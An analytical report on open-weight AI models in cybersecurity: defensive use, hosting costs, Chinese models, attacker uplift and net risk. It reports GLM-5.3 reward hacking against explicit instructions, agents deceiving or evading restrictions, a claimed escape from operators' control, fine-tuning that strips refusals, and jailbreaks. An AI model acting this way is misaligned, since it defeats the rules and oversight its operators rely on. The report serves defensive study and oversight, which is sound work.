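A model may also ignore its instructions even without an attacker. When the company Irregular tested how well GLM-5.3 follows instructions, it explicitly told the model not to output code from memory. According to Pogorelec, the model repeatedly wrote out memorised code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by breaking a rule that the score does not measure.

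This test is limited evidence about dangerous actions, because a model that has memorised a program may find it hard to avoid reproducing it but has no similar difficulty in leaving a server alone. The published account also doesn't give the share of attempts in which GLM-5.3 broke the rule. But the test shows that a correct answer can hide a violation, and in incident response the violation could be a deleted file or a login to a machine the agent was told not to touch.

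Irregular advises operators to monitor a model's reasoning as well as its actions and results, and to test how reliably it follows restrictions before giving it more freedom. A team that runs its own copy of the model can save the full reasoning text, which some hosted services show only in part. CrowdStrike found plans in R1's reasoning for answers that the model then refused to give. But reasoning text can leave things out, so the record of commands is better evidence of what an agent did.

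A written instruction should never be the only thing that stops an agent from taking a harmful action. If an agent must not delete evidence, it should work on a copy, and if it must not contact the intruder's server, the network should block the connection. To test whether an agent follows instructions, the team can give it a task that it could finish faster by ignoring a rule that is harmless to break, then check the logs to see whether it did. The team should repeat the test with different rules, because obeying one rule is only weak evidence that the agent will obey another.

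This problem also affects non-Chinese models. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne cites at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control, whereas OpenAI's models did so before they reached Hugging Face.

### Attacks on the software around the model

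Running a model requires a serving program that loads the weights and answers requests. That program, the harness and the many components they depend on can all have ordinary software vulnerabilities. In 2024 the security company Wiz found one in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The flaw could let an outsider who reached the server run code on it, and testing the model would not have revealed it.

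In August, Tucker (2026) reported on attacks on open-source AI in *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*. There is less public evidence about how often attackers break into the servers that run models. But such a server would be valuable to an intruder, since it may hold incident evidence and private code as well as the model.

Most of the defences are standard security practice. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends isolating the storage that holds the weights and regularly scanning for vulnerabilities in the systems that manage them. Theft matters little for weights that anyone can download, unless the team has fine-tuned them on private data. But any weights can be tampered with, so the serving program should have read-only access to them. It should also require a login and accept connections only from the harness.

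Updates are easy to forget on an isolated server, so a team needs a regular way to bring in fixes. For example, it could check them on another machine and transfer them once a week. The team should repeat its installation check afterwards, because an update to the serving program can change a model's results.

### Chinese models

Most of the strongest open-weight models for security work are Chinese, so a team that refuses to use them gives up a lot of capability. *Red Lines* (2026), an American policy report, calls advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security". People in this debate often confuse evidence about Chinese services and apps with evidence about the model weights.

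Anyone who uses a Chinese developer's own app or online service sends their prompts and files to a company that must obey Chinese law. VentureBeat lists an exposed DeepSeek database and weaknesses in its iPhone app among the company's security failures. These are good reasons not to send incident evidence to such a service, but they don't apply to a downloaded copy of the model. Running the weights on an isolated server keeps data from reaching the developer, because weights are only numbers and cannot send data by themselves. An agent with internet access could still send data out, whichever country its model came from.

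Running a model locally does not remove anything it learned in training. CrowdStrike tested R1's raw weights rather than DeepSeek's service, so the insecure code and the refusals would appear on a private server too. A downloaded model also remains susceptible to hijacking and keeps any backdoor that the developer or one of its employees might have planted. No public evidence shows a deliberate backdoor in a leading Chinese model, although current methods could easily miss one.

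China might also restrict supply, whether or not the United States imposes a ban. *The Model You Downloaded*, in the newsletter siliconsandstudio, cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's leading models. Under such limits, a team could keep using a model it had already downloaded but would not get its successor.

American alternatives vary in measured security ability. Google's Gemma 4 31B did well at catching attacks in triage but raised many false alarms, and it found far fewer software flaws than GLM-5.3. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was weaker at triage, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has shown promise mainly in simulated network defence. Mistral, in France, is the best-known European developer, but its models have far fewer published security results than Chinese ones, so a European team would have to rely mainly on its own test.

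For most companies, a Chinese model on an isolated server with no credentials is a reasonable choice for analysing malware or searching their own code. They should be more reluctant to let it write patches that nobody reviews. Defence contractors and government bodies may have to avoid Chinese models regardless of the technical evidence, because their customers or regulators forbid them. Companies lose little by avoiding Chinese models for triage, where a small American model already catches most attacks.

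### Hardware and what it costs

The memory needed to hold a model's weights depends on how many parameters it has and how precisely each is stored:

Memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, so it needs about 744 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter and 372 GB at 4 bits. It uses only some of its parameters for each word, but all of them have to be in memory. It also needs memory for the text it is processing, and this amount grows with the length of the text and the number of agents running at once.

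CAISI ran the 8-bit version on rented servers with several types of Nvidia processor, including the H200, which has 141 GB of memory. Eight H200s provide 1,128 GB, which leaves 384 GB for working memory after loading the model. A 4-bit version would fit on four H200s, which provide 564 GB, and leave 192 GB. KIberblick reported a 217 GB minimum for GLM-5.3, which would allow only about 2.3 bits per parameter if that model is the same size as the one CAISI ran. Compression that severe is likely to affect quality.

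EvoLink, which resells access to AI models, lists GLM-5.3 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Server prices vary widely between sellers and contracts, so the other prices below are round-number assumptions that a team should replace with its own quotes.

| Option | Price | What it comes to |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, paid by the token | $1.40 in, $4.40 out per million | $184 for an investigation with 100 million tokens in and 10 million out |
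| Large model, rented server with eight H200s | $24 an hour (assumed) | $2,880 for five days, or $210,000 for a year |
| Large model, purchased server with eight H200s | $350,000, plus $30,000 a year to run (assumed) | $147,000 a year over three years |
| Small model, one workstation | $5,000 (assumed) | About $1,700 a year over three years, plus electricity |

At these prices, buying a server is cheaper than renting one only if the team would otherwise rent for more than about 6,100 hours a year, or 17 hours a day. A software company that scans code around the clock might reach that. An incident-response team probably would not, but it might buy a server anyway because its evidence must stay on site. These figures exclude salaries for the staff who run the machines, which could easily exceed the rent.

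Paying by the token is by far the cheapest option for occasional use. With ten tokens of input for every token of output, a rented server becomes cheaper only above about 14 million tokens an hour, or 4,000 a second. But paying by the token means sending evidence to an outside company, so the team gives up confidentiality, one of its main reasons for choosing an open-weight model. It makes most sense for public code and for trials with invented data.

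A smaller model is often enough. One with 27 billion parameters needs 27 GB of memory at 8 bits or 13.5 GB at 4 bits, which fits on a good graphics card. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's scans, Qwen 3.8, a model of that size, found about four-fifths as many flaws as GLM-5.3, and an even smaller Qwen model did well at triage. Small models are riskier for long investigations, where even large ones struggle. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the self-hosted GLM-5.2 did best on short, well-defined tasks.

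A mid-sized team could sensibly run a small model on its own workstation for daily work and a large one on a rented server for serious incidents. The rental account should be separate from the company's normal accounts, so that an intruder who has taken those over cannot reach it. The team also needs to store the large model's files near the server in advance, because moving 744 GB takes about an hour and 40 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, and more than 16 hours at a tenth of that speed. In a rehearsal, the team would discover this delay and find out whether the rental company has eight processors free on a weekend night.

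## What the same models give attackers

Attackers who download an open-weight model get, like security teams, a private copy that no provider can monitor, restrict or withdraw. Judging how much this helps them requires separating what a model can do in tests, what attackers have been seen using, and what harm followed, because a model that builds exploits in a laboratory may never appear in a real attack, and attackers may use a model heavily without doing more damage than before. Test results are by far the most detailed evidence, while damage is hard to trace to any particular model.

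### What GLM-5.3 can do in tests

Anthropic's September study compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Chance could easily produce that difference.

Another test gave the models 100 tasks that required taking control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic concludes that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. The number of successes is small, though, and a model with a true success rate of 2% would score zero on 100 tasks about one time in eight.

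The study also included less formal trials. In one, a researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and supervised it for less than an hour. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer, much as it later did in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. But Anthropic's security researchers supervised the trials, so the results don't show what a beginner could achieve in the same time.

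Other organisations have tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and published very different figures:

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | Mythos Preview 14% | Complete exploits, as a share of all attempts |
| CAISI | 61.1% | Best American model 100% | Points, including partial success; best of three attempts |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8 32.6% | Points, including partial success; one attempt |
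| Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5 78.0% | Points, including partial success |

These results are more consistent than they look. Anthropic's figure is low because Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57.2% in July and later gave GLM-5.3 61.1%, which supports Anthropic's finding that the two models are close, provided CAISI scored both the same way. However, newer closed models are well ahead of Mythos Preview. On the broader ExploitGym test, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 9.4% and the best American model 44.4%. CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off, as it did in July.

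The Japanese institute's evaluation shows how quickly such findings go out of date. On 2 October the institute reported, based on a test of GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. Four weeks later it published results for GLM-5.3, which reached the most serious level of control in eight of the 41 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 reached it in one and GLM-5.2 in none.

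The institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion because GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 points out of 16 in its first test, less than its predecessor. 日本時事新聞 reports that in 32 tasks the model never submitted anything for grading. After the testers changed three settings in the harness, its score rose to 8.34. Attackers can adjust a harness too, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

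ExploitBench runs V8, Chrome's JavaScript component, without the further protections of a complete browser, so an exploit that succeeds in the benchmark would not necessarily give an attacker control of someone's computer. The flaws it tests are also public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen exploits for some of them in training, which could have raised its score. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since the institute estimates that all 41 tasks cost about $679 in model use.

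### How well the safeguards hold

Anthropic's researchers tried three ways of getting GLM-5.3 to help with simulated attacks, 50 times each. The methods worked in 64%, 92% and 100% of attempts, respectively. Only the first allows a direct comparison with Claude, which refused when the researchers tried that method. The other two require more control over the model than Anthropic gives its customers, so their success rates measure what publishing the weights allows rather than how well Z.ai trained the model to refuse.

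Anthropic also altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%. This cost about $4,400 in computing, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for $1,200. Many attackers would not have to pay even that, because other people put altered versions online within days of the model's release.

According to The Next Web, the older GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack tasks in SaferAI's tests, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the benchmark. An attacker may therefore get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses. GLM-5.2 did refuse most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but an attacker can leave out the malicious purpose. Claude's refusals in SaferAI's benchmark would also have stopped a defender who needed to do the same tasks.

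Some hosted models also have weak safeguards. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can block a jailbreak once they learn of it, but Z.ai cannot do so for downloaded copies.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors, and that defenders can benefit from them too. The conclusion about malicious actors suits Anthropic commercially, but CAISI and the Japanese institute have independently confirmed that the model is good at writing exploits. None of these tests can show whether criminals have taken advantage of it.

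### What attackers have been using

Official warnings about AI-enabled attacks became much more frequent in autumn 2026. They contain little evidence about open-weight models in particular:

| Event | Role of AI | Role of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Wave of vulnerability disclosures, October | Credited with helping to find flaws | Not identified |
| Breach reports in Japan, 1–16 October | Suspected in many cases | Not identified |
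| UK warning, 24 November | Identified | Named as one of two likely sources, without a count |
| FBI warning, 5 December | Identified | Not identified |

The UK warning comes closest to identifying open-weight models. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), by three staff members of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes AI-assisted attacks on organisations in several sectors. The attackers used harnesses that other people had built for authorised security testing. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributes the attacks' low cost largely to these harnesses, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

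The resellers sell access to hosted models without permission. An attacker who buys from one is using a closed model, so the NCSC's wording covers both open-weight and closed models and does not indicate which is more common. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, just before the rise began. The timing alone is weak evidence of a connection, because attackers could also get stronger models from resellers.

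The NCSC identified Artex as the harness attracting most attention. Artex was reportedly involved in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Identifying the harness does not show which model was used, because the same harness can often work with several. The FBI issued a broader warning later, on 5 December. According to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

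Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate was at least seven times higher in October. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but this is unconfirmed. There can also be more reports than attacks, because one break-in at a shared supplier may oblige many companies to report.

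The October disclosures show that vulnerabilities are being repaired, but they are not evidence of attacks. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI in general with speeding up this work. Open-weight models may have found some of the flaws, since Z.ai's ledger of findings includes parts of the Linux kernel, but nobody has published what share they found.

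When Horne gave these figures on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks since September. The two statements are compatible because the attacks the NCSC described used familiar weaknesses, so they do not show that attackers had begun to exploit the newly disclosed flaws in large numbers.

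In at least one reported case, attackers ran an open-weight model themselves. According to the Japanese institute, they installed it in a cloud environment they had taken over, so the victim paid for the hardware. A company that sees unexplained use of graphics processors in its cloud account should therefore investigate it as a possible intrusion.

### What harm followed

*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks in the NCSC's warning caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. An attacker can use a foothold later to steal data or demand a ransom, so the full damage may not be known for months. There is no public estimate of these attacks' cost, and no way yet to tell how much of it came from attacks that used open-weight models.

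The more useful measure would be uplift, which is what a model lets someone do beyond what their existing tools allow. The NCSC found that the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness and used tools that a typical attacker could already get. The attackers gained speed, persistence and low cost. An agent can search thoroughly, learn from its failures at once and, within minutes, find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

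AI agents can help an intruder cause a great deal of harm without teaching them anything new, because the intruder can check many more companies. Suppose one company in 200 has left a key exposed. An intruder who can check 20 companies a week will find such a key about once every ten weeks, while one whose agents check 2,000 will find about ten a week, giving them 100 times as many victims to choose from.

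These attacks have little in common with the most impressive tests of GLM-5.3. Trying exposed keys on thousands of servers mostly takes patience rather than the rare skill needed to build a browser exploit from unknown flaws. A much weaker model might have been enough for many of the attacks the NCSC saw. The tests are better evidence of what attackers might do next than of how they carried out this autumn's attacks.

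The NCSC also says that best practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and that current harnesses are noisy and so easy to detect. It warns that future ones may be designed for stealth, so defenders can't count on every AI-enabled intruder setting off hundreds of alerts.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, considers the public evidence of harm from GLM-5.3 weak. He observed on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*). This is a fair objection to anyone who treats test scores as proof of damage. But a month is a short time to discover, investigate and publicly report an intrusion, and the NCSC's warning came seven weeks later. Lambert's point also depends on investigators being able to recognise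 GLM-5.3 when attackers use it.

### What attackers could do without open weights

Attackers were already using hosted models for serious work. A review of Anthropic's first year of threat reports by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya describes a state-sponsored group that connected Claude Code to other tools and turned it into an autonomous attack platform. Use of Claude for phishing messages fell by 8.6% in the same data, which the firm takes as a sign that attackers had moved on to more significant tasks.

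In its analysis of misuse, Anthropic found a similar change in who attempts complete attacks. It found that the most skilled attackers are no longer the only ones who can work through every stage, from entry to final objective. Anthropic expects the harness to become the main difference between dangerous users and the rest, because many people will soon be asking models for the same techniques.

Harnesses are becoming easier to get. Security Affairs' *Cybercriminals Are Leveraging Autonomous AI Offensive Security Agents* cites a July report by the security company Resecurity, which found that agents for offensive testing were increasingly available to criminals without the skill to carry out sophisticated attacks themselves. Resecurity sells protection against such threats, but the NCSC gave a similar warning four months later.

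Closed models have also broken into real systems without any criminal involved. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems during security tests. They usually got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Models in such tests often lack the safeguards that customers get, so an ordinary subscriber might not be able to make a model break in this way.

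All this reduces how much of the harm can be blamed on open weights. If GLM-5.3 had never been published, a determined attacker could still have disguised requests to a hosted model or bought access from a reseller. The hosted model might even have been better, since open-weight models lag behind in capability.

Open weights also remove the risk of a ban. An attacker banned from a hosted model has to start again with a new account, which takes time and may mean losing the work in progress. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that private agents could transform organised cybercrime because they can help with many tasks at once. He thinks criminals could supervise teams of agents through a whole intrusion, as Anthropic has already documented with its own hosted models, and step in only occasionally.

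Saxe's argument is about potential uplift, which will vary between attackers. A well-funded state group could probably train or adapt its own model anyway. A criminal whose accounts keep getting banned gains more from a private copy. Someone who can't run a server gains little directly but may be able to rent an altered model from someone who can.

### Why private use is hard to measure

The provider usually holds the records that show which model was used. When someone misuses Claude, Anthropic has the account, the requests and the answers, and can match them with what happened to the victim. But only the attacker has those records if they run GLM-5.3 on their own server. The victim sees commands and network traffic, which may look the same whichever model produced them. The agents also use the same standard security tools as human attackers, which makes the model even harder to identify.

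Hugging Face recovered some of the intruder's own logs but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI made the connection. If the agent had been a private copy of an open-weight model, no developer could have made that connection, and the case might have remained unsolved. Many readers could then have taken it as an example of criminals using open models.

Many of the unidentified attacks could therefore have involved open-weight models. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid monitoring. If so, published threat reports overrepresent careless attackers and those who prefer hosted models. A provider that gets better at banning criminals could see misuse fall because they have moved elsewhere.

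Investigators can easily overestimate attackers' use of open-weight models. An investigator who sees hundreds of fast, parallel actions may suspect an open-weight model because hosted models are supposed to refuse such requests, when the attacker was using resold access to a hosted model. Ordinary scanning programs also work quickly and in parallel, so the attack may not have involved a language model at all. Such mistakes become more likely once officials and journalists expect a wave of attacks with open models.

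In an invented example, investigators identify the model in 100 of 1,000 AI-enabled intrusions, of which 90 used hosted models and 10 used open-weight ones. The true share of intrusions using open-weight models could be anywhere from 1% to 91%, because the other 900 could all have used hosted models or all have used open-weight ones. It would be a mistake to apply the 10% share from the identified cases to the rest, since attackers who run a model privately are the least likely to be identified.

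Better evidence will probably come from machines that attackers leave behind or police seize, because these may still contain the weights, the harness and its logs. A victim can help by copying any server the intruder used before wiping it, including rented servers in the victim's own cloud account. The victim should also record separately whether there is evidence of AI, of a particular harness and of a particular model, because investigators cannot later tell from the label "AI-enabled attack" alone whether open weights made a difference.

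## Judging whether defenders gain more than attackers

To judge whether releasing an open-weight model does more harm than good, we have to compare the world with that release to the world without it. Even a complete count of attacks that used open-weight models would not be enough. Some of the attackers would have used another model instead, and nobody can count the attacks that failed because a defender had already used an open-weight model to fix the flaw.

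No study appears to have measured whether defenders gain more than attackers from any open-weight model. Thinking Machines, which publishes its own models, calls the net effect on security uncertain in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the net effect based on their Firefox attacks. The existing evidence can only show which conditions favour defenders and which favour attackers.

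### The world with a release and the world without it

An organisation's expected loss from attacks depends on three quantities:

expected loss = attempted attacks × chance that each succeeds × average damage

Releasing an open-weight model gives more people the means to attack, so it probably raises the number of attempts. It can also lower each attempt's chance of success, if defenders use the model to fix flaws or catch intruders. If the average damage per successful attack stays the same, an organisation facing 50% more attempts can expect smaller losses only if the chance of success falls by more than a third. If attempts rise tenfold, the chance has to fall by more than 90%.

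The effect of releasing GLM-5.3 depends on what attackers and defenders would have had without it. Attackers would still have had GLM-5.2 and resold access to hosted models, and from November they could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai's release on 28 August therefore gave both sides a model of comparable strength that they could run privately about ten weeks early. The effect of the release is what they did with those ten weeks, which is far less than everything people will ever do with GLM-5.3. This assumes that Moonshot would have published Kimi K3.1 Pro anyway. A rule that stopped every developer from publishing such weights would have a larger effect, but it would have to bind both Chinese and American companies.

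Those weeks may have helped attackers more than defenders, because GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits but had mixed results at finding flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai was trying to make the model better at finding flaws, and that its ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. If that is typical, a developer cannot easily release a model with the skill defenders want most, finding flaws, without also releasing the ability to exploit them.

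Thinking Machines made a similar comparison for its Inkling models and concluded that they probably would not add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. It tested the models itself, had four outside organisations test them, and fine-tuned them to bring out their most harmful abilities. This comparison is right for a single release but can mislead over a series of releases, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each add 5% to what attackers can do, the total increase is 63%. A developer also cannot make this argument about a model that leads the field, as GLM-5.3 did in August.

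### Why slow updates favour attackers

Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, judges that AI tends to favour defenders slightly. A model can watch a whole network at once and react as fast as an automated attack. Defenders can also pool their data and tools, while attackers have to work in secret. Withers describes three developments that could reverse this:

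- **Cost.** If the best results require a lot of computing, defenders may be unable to afford them for every system they own, while an attacker can spend heavily on one weak point.
- **Full automation.** Agents that carry out entire attacks would remove the months of human preparation that now limit sophisticated operations.
- **Unreliable models.** A defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server does real damage, while an attacker whose agent fails can usually try again.

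Cheap open-weight models let defenders afford to scan much more code, but they do little to reduce unreliability, and they make automation easier for both sides. Withers concludes that the net advantage is "not predetermined" and will differ between tools. That still seems right after a year of much stronger models.

How an organisation responds may matter more than its tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) starts from Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding about what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding flaws. Extra investment tends to help attackers when investment is low, because defenders have probably not found the same flaws yet, but at high levels it helps defenders, who can eventually find nearly all of them.

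A small example shows why this happens and when it fails. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders have equally good models, and each side independently finds a share *s* of the flaws. The organisation installs a share *f* of its fixes in time. Attackers can then use:

usable flaws = 100 × s × (1 − f × s)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every fix is in time | Usable flaws if 30% of fixes are in time |
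|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 25 | 42.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 65.7 |

As models improve, the organisation that installs every fix becomes more exposed at first and then less exposed, while the slow organisation only becomes more exposed. Under these assumptions, better models on both sides can reduce an organisation's exposure only if it installs more than half of its fixes in time. Real models often find the same flaws, which makes each fix more valuable than in the example. But even if both sides always found the same flaws, the slow organisation would still go from 7 usable flaws to 63.

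Many organisations are slow to adopt basic security measures. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. They call such businesses trailing-edge organisations, and argue that neglecting security used to be fairly rational because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, so most badly protected companies escaped notice. AI agents remove that protection by making each additional attack cheap.

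Knowing about the problem is not enough to fix it. The credit agency Equifax received a warning about a flaw in its web software in March 2017 and updated most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application, and attackers broke in through it two months later. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic updates and a proper inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had implemented neither.

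Murphy and Stone think that AI might have found the forgotten application by building an inventory from logs and network traffic. They also expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage at spotting intruders, because they can observe and change their own networks. But networks differ, so each company has to pay to connect the tools to its own systems, which can take years. Murphy and Stone wrote in August 2025, before any of the models discussed here existed. Their forecast of more attacks on familiar weaknesses fits the NCSC's warning of November 2026 well, though that warning did not establish how much open-weight models contributed.

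### A cloud company, a hospital and a volunteer project

A large cloud company may gain more from AI than any other defender, but it has little need for open weights. It controls much of the software it runs and can update its own servers without waiting for customers. Murphy and Stone cite Google, which used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite and fixed it before release. Such a company probably has vetted access to closed models that are stronger than any it could download. Releasing a model's weights also changes little for the state-backed groups that attack it, since they already have money and skilled staff. Its main exposure is probably through customers who leave passwords or badly written programs on its machines.

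A small hospital with a two-person security team cannot do much with a downloaded model, but it may well face more attackers who use one effectively. The 2017 WannaCry attack severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. The hospital can benefit indirectly if its incident-response firm uses an open-weight model or its suppliers find more flaws, but it has to wait for the suppliers' updates. In 2014, after researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, some equipment makers took weeks to pass on a simple fix. Others had gone out of business, so their customers never got it.

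Subsidised help may do more for the hospital than any model it could download. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in cheaper access, training and technical support for essential services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says the company is also supplying its models to the security companies that smaller organisations already hire. But these programmes would probably exist whether or not Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, so they don't count as benefits of the release. In the short term, such a release probably leaves the hospital worse off.

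Whether a volunteer software project gains more than its attackers from an open-weight model depends mostly on who checks the findings. The project's code is public, and Murphy and Stone warn that an attacker with a large computing budget could understand parts of it better than the maintainers do. An open-weight model lets the maintainers, and companies that depend on the project, search the code without anyone's permission. The volunteers then receive more reports than they can handle. Patch the Planet addresses this problem. OpenAI founded the initiative with the security company Trail of Bits and helps fund it, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI says experts validate the findings and help develop and test patches, while maintainers decide what to accept. A project with that kind of help probably gains from a model's release, but one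 that receives only unchecked reports may not.

The project's users gain more if they update promptly, because every public fix also shows attackers where to find a flaw in older versions. If the project repairs twice as many flaws, users who update promptly are safer, but attackers get twice as many clues for attacking everyone else. A patch can also point to flaws it doesn't repair. In 2025, days after Microsoft patched a flaw in its file-sharing program SharePoint, Chinese state attackers began using a similar flaw that was still unpatched.

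### The case for wide access

In June, Joshua Saxe called GLM-5.2 the real security emergency, but on 1 July, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) opposed restricting either kind of model. Both positions rest on his argument that attackers had held back from hosted models because the provider's logs could later expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk by giving them a capable model they can run privately. He therefore thinks that restricting the best closed models mainly hurts defenders, who are content to work under a provider's supervision.

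He also expects defenders to make better use of AI because they outnumber attackers, own far more computing power and control the systems under attack. He argues that a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds less to its abilities than to those of defenders. He points out that criminals have had convincing AI-written messages for years without transforming their operations.

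Some of this is persuasive, particularly the point about monitoring, but Saxe doesn't measure how many attackers the logs deterred. Greater numbers also help defenders only if they can act. His own priorities include exposed administration pages, missing multi-factor authentication and outdated software, problems that Murphy and Stone found companies leaving unfixed for years. Axios reported that by 25 June hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get round GLM-5.2's safeguards.

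Saxe goes further and wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He admits that this would help attackers, but thinks it more dangerous for Chinese-controlled models to run commands on servers throughout the democratic world. There is no public evidence of a deliberate backdoor in a leading Chinese model, so he is weighing a possible future harm against one that is more likely but perhaps smaller. A government might reasonably accept his judgement, but a hospital that receives the additional attacks has less reason to.

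In early October, Nathan Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. His main evidence was that little had visibly gone wrong in the month after the release of GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos.

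Lambert (2026) qualified this argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He largely stands by it but says he is nervous about it and is not a security expert. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry handles software. He still stresses that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, for example, an attacker would also have to get people to visit the prepared page.

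A larger problem with the original claim is that selected defenders had a head start. GLM-5.3's weights came out nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and these defenders had spent that time finding and fixing flaws. A calm September therefore can't show what would have happened in April, when they had barely begun. Supporters of the head start can't prove that it kept September calm either, because attackers may have needed more than a month to adopt the model.

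Hugging Face and Z.ai argue that defenders benefit from wide access to open-weight models. Two coalitions, one of 76 companies and one with 37 members, make the same case and are urging Washington to preserve that access. According to a short summary by the Royal Australian Air Force, the coalitions cite a recent incident in which locally run models allowed analysis that closed systems would not provide. This is a strong argument against taking existing models away from defenders, but a much weaker one for publishing more capable models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation, the best-known case of this kind.

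Some people support open models for reasons other than security. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from accumulating too much power. Someone who accepts this could favour publishing model weights even if it led to somewhat more attacks.

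### The case for a head start

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all argue that defenders have limited time to prepare. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This argument depends on defenders using those months, not on anyone stopping open-weight models permanently.

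*The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, makes the most optimistic case for defenders. Brockman asked one of the company's publicly available models to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and spent about an hour fixing them. He expects AI to favour defenders eventually, by writing much safer code and proving mathematically that programs have certain security properties. If he is right, most of the danger lies in the transition, while old software is still in use and attackers can easily search it for flaws.

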